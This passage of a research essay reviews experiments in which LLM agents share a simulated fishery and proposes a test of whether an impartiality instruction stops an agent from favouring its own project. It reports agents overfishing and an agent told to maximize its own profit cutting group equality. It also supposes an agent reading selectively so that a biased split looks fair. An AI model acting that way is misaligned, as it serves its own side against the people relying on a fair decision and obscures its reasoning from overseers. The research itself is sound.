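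*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes a comparison that resembles a real veil of ignorance. Five agents manage a shared fishery and can agree to remove one of their number. The same removal passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would go, and 55% when the removal was deferred, which presumably left the agent's identity open. This is consistent with agents accepting a harsh rule more readily when they don't know whom it will hurt. But deferring a removal also changes its timing, and agents may be reluctant to expel any named agent, not only themselves.

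### What if everyone did the same?

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested an instruction based on *universalization*, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody acted as you do. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running the same model share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish remaining at the end of each month double, up to that limit. A full lake therefore refills each month if the agents catch at most 50 tons in total, or 10 tons per agent.

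Most of the models overfished. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for an average of 9.3 months, and several models exhausted it in the first month. The researchers then added a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount. This lengthened survival by an average of four months and raised the average agent's total catch by 29 units.

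The improvement doesn't show that the agents became less selfish. Emptying the lake in the first month gives each agent 20 tons, while fishing sustainably for a year gives each 120. An agent maximizing only its own catch would also have reason to preserve the lake if it expected the others to do the same.

The statement also gives the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have to calculate. When models had to choose a catch on their own in a separate test, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Telling them the limit without asking them to imagine what everyone does might have worked equally well. Piatti and colleagues attribute the overfishing to a failure to foresee its long-term effects, an explanation that *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also considers. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls the statement a "hint" and leaves it out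 of its version of the simulation.

Piatti and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of instruction by adding a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and telling it to maximize its own profit without regard for the others' welfare. The equality score fell from 94 to 72 out of 100, and average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. However, the newcomer hadn't seen the group's earlier rounds, so its goal may not explain the whole change.

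The five original agents all hold the same position, so the universalization test can't measure a role effect. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces unequal positions by giving one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. Universalization is harder to apply there, because asking "What if everyone did this?" may not restrain the only agent that can. A veil of ignorance would make that agent consider being one of the others.

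### The missing test with agents

None of these studies tests whether telling an agent with its own target to be impartial stops it from favoring its side. One reason is that, as Han and colleagues point out, earlier work on fairness in resource allocation mostly treated models as third-party planners, which have no side to favor.

A suitable test could have an agent divide 100 hours of computing time between two software projects, A and B. Each project would use its share to run real jobs, and jobs that got no time wouldn't run, so the decision would have consequences outside the prompt. The agent would lead A, lead B or belong to neither project. A leader's target would be to finish as many of its own project's jobs as possible. A neutral agent would have the same tools and information as a leader.

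Researchers would run all three versions with and without an instruction such as "Divide the hours impartially between the projects", which makes six conditions. For each set of three, they would calculate average self-favoring as before. The effect of the instruction is

self-favoring without the instruction − self-favoring with it.

In the earlier example with two departments, self-favoring does not change under the instruction that only evens out the split, and it falls by 10 under the one that removes it. It falls by 20 under the instruction that overcorrects, so researchers should also check that the remaining self-favoring is close to zero. They can use the neutral agent's answers to check whether the instruction changed the split for everyone.

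If the hours given to A have a standard deviation of 10 hours across runs in every condition, 100 runs per condition would estimate the effect with a standard error of 1 hour. The runs should cover many wordings and swap the projects' names and order.

The test would need a few other controls:

- **An unrelated sentence.** Some models in the software-upgrade test changed their answers after almost any addition to the prompt. A sentence of similar length that doesn't mention fairness would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction's content.
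- **A fixed place for the instruction.** In *Position is Power* (2025), models ranked people for scarce resources such as organ transplants. Demographic details changed most models' rankings more when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message. An impartiality instruction may also depend on where it appears.
- **A count of refusals.** An instruction that makes the agent refuse more often could distort the averages, as in Bose's group experiment.
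- **A leader without a target.** Some runs should make the agent the leader of a project but give it no goal of finishing that project's jobs. This would separate the effect of the title from the effect of the target.

Researchers should also record which files the agent opens before it decides. An agent that leads A might study A's jobs in detail and only glance at B's, then divide the hours in a way that looks fair given what it has read. An instruction about the final split might not change what the agent reads. To test this, researchers could give some agents a complete summary of both projects and let others look up the information themselves. If the instruction removed self-favoring only in agents that had the summary, the remaining bias in the others would come from what they chose to look up.
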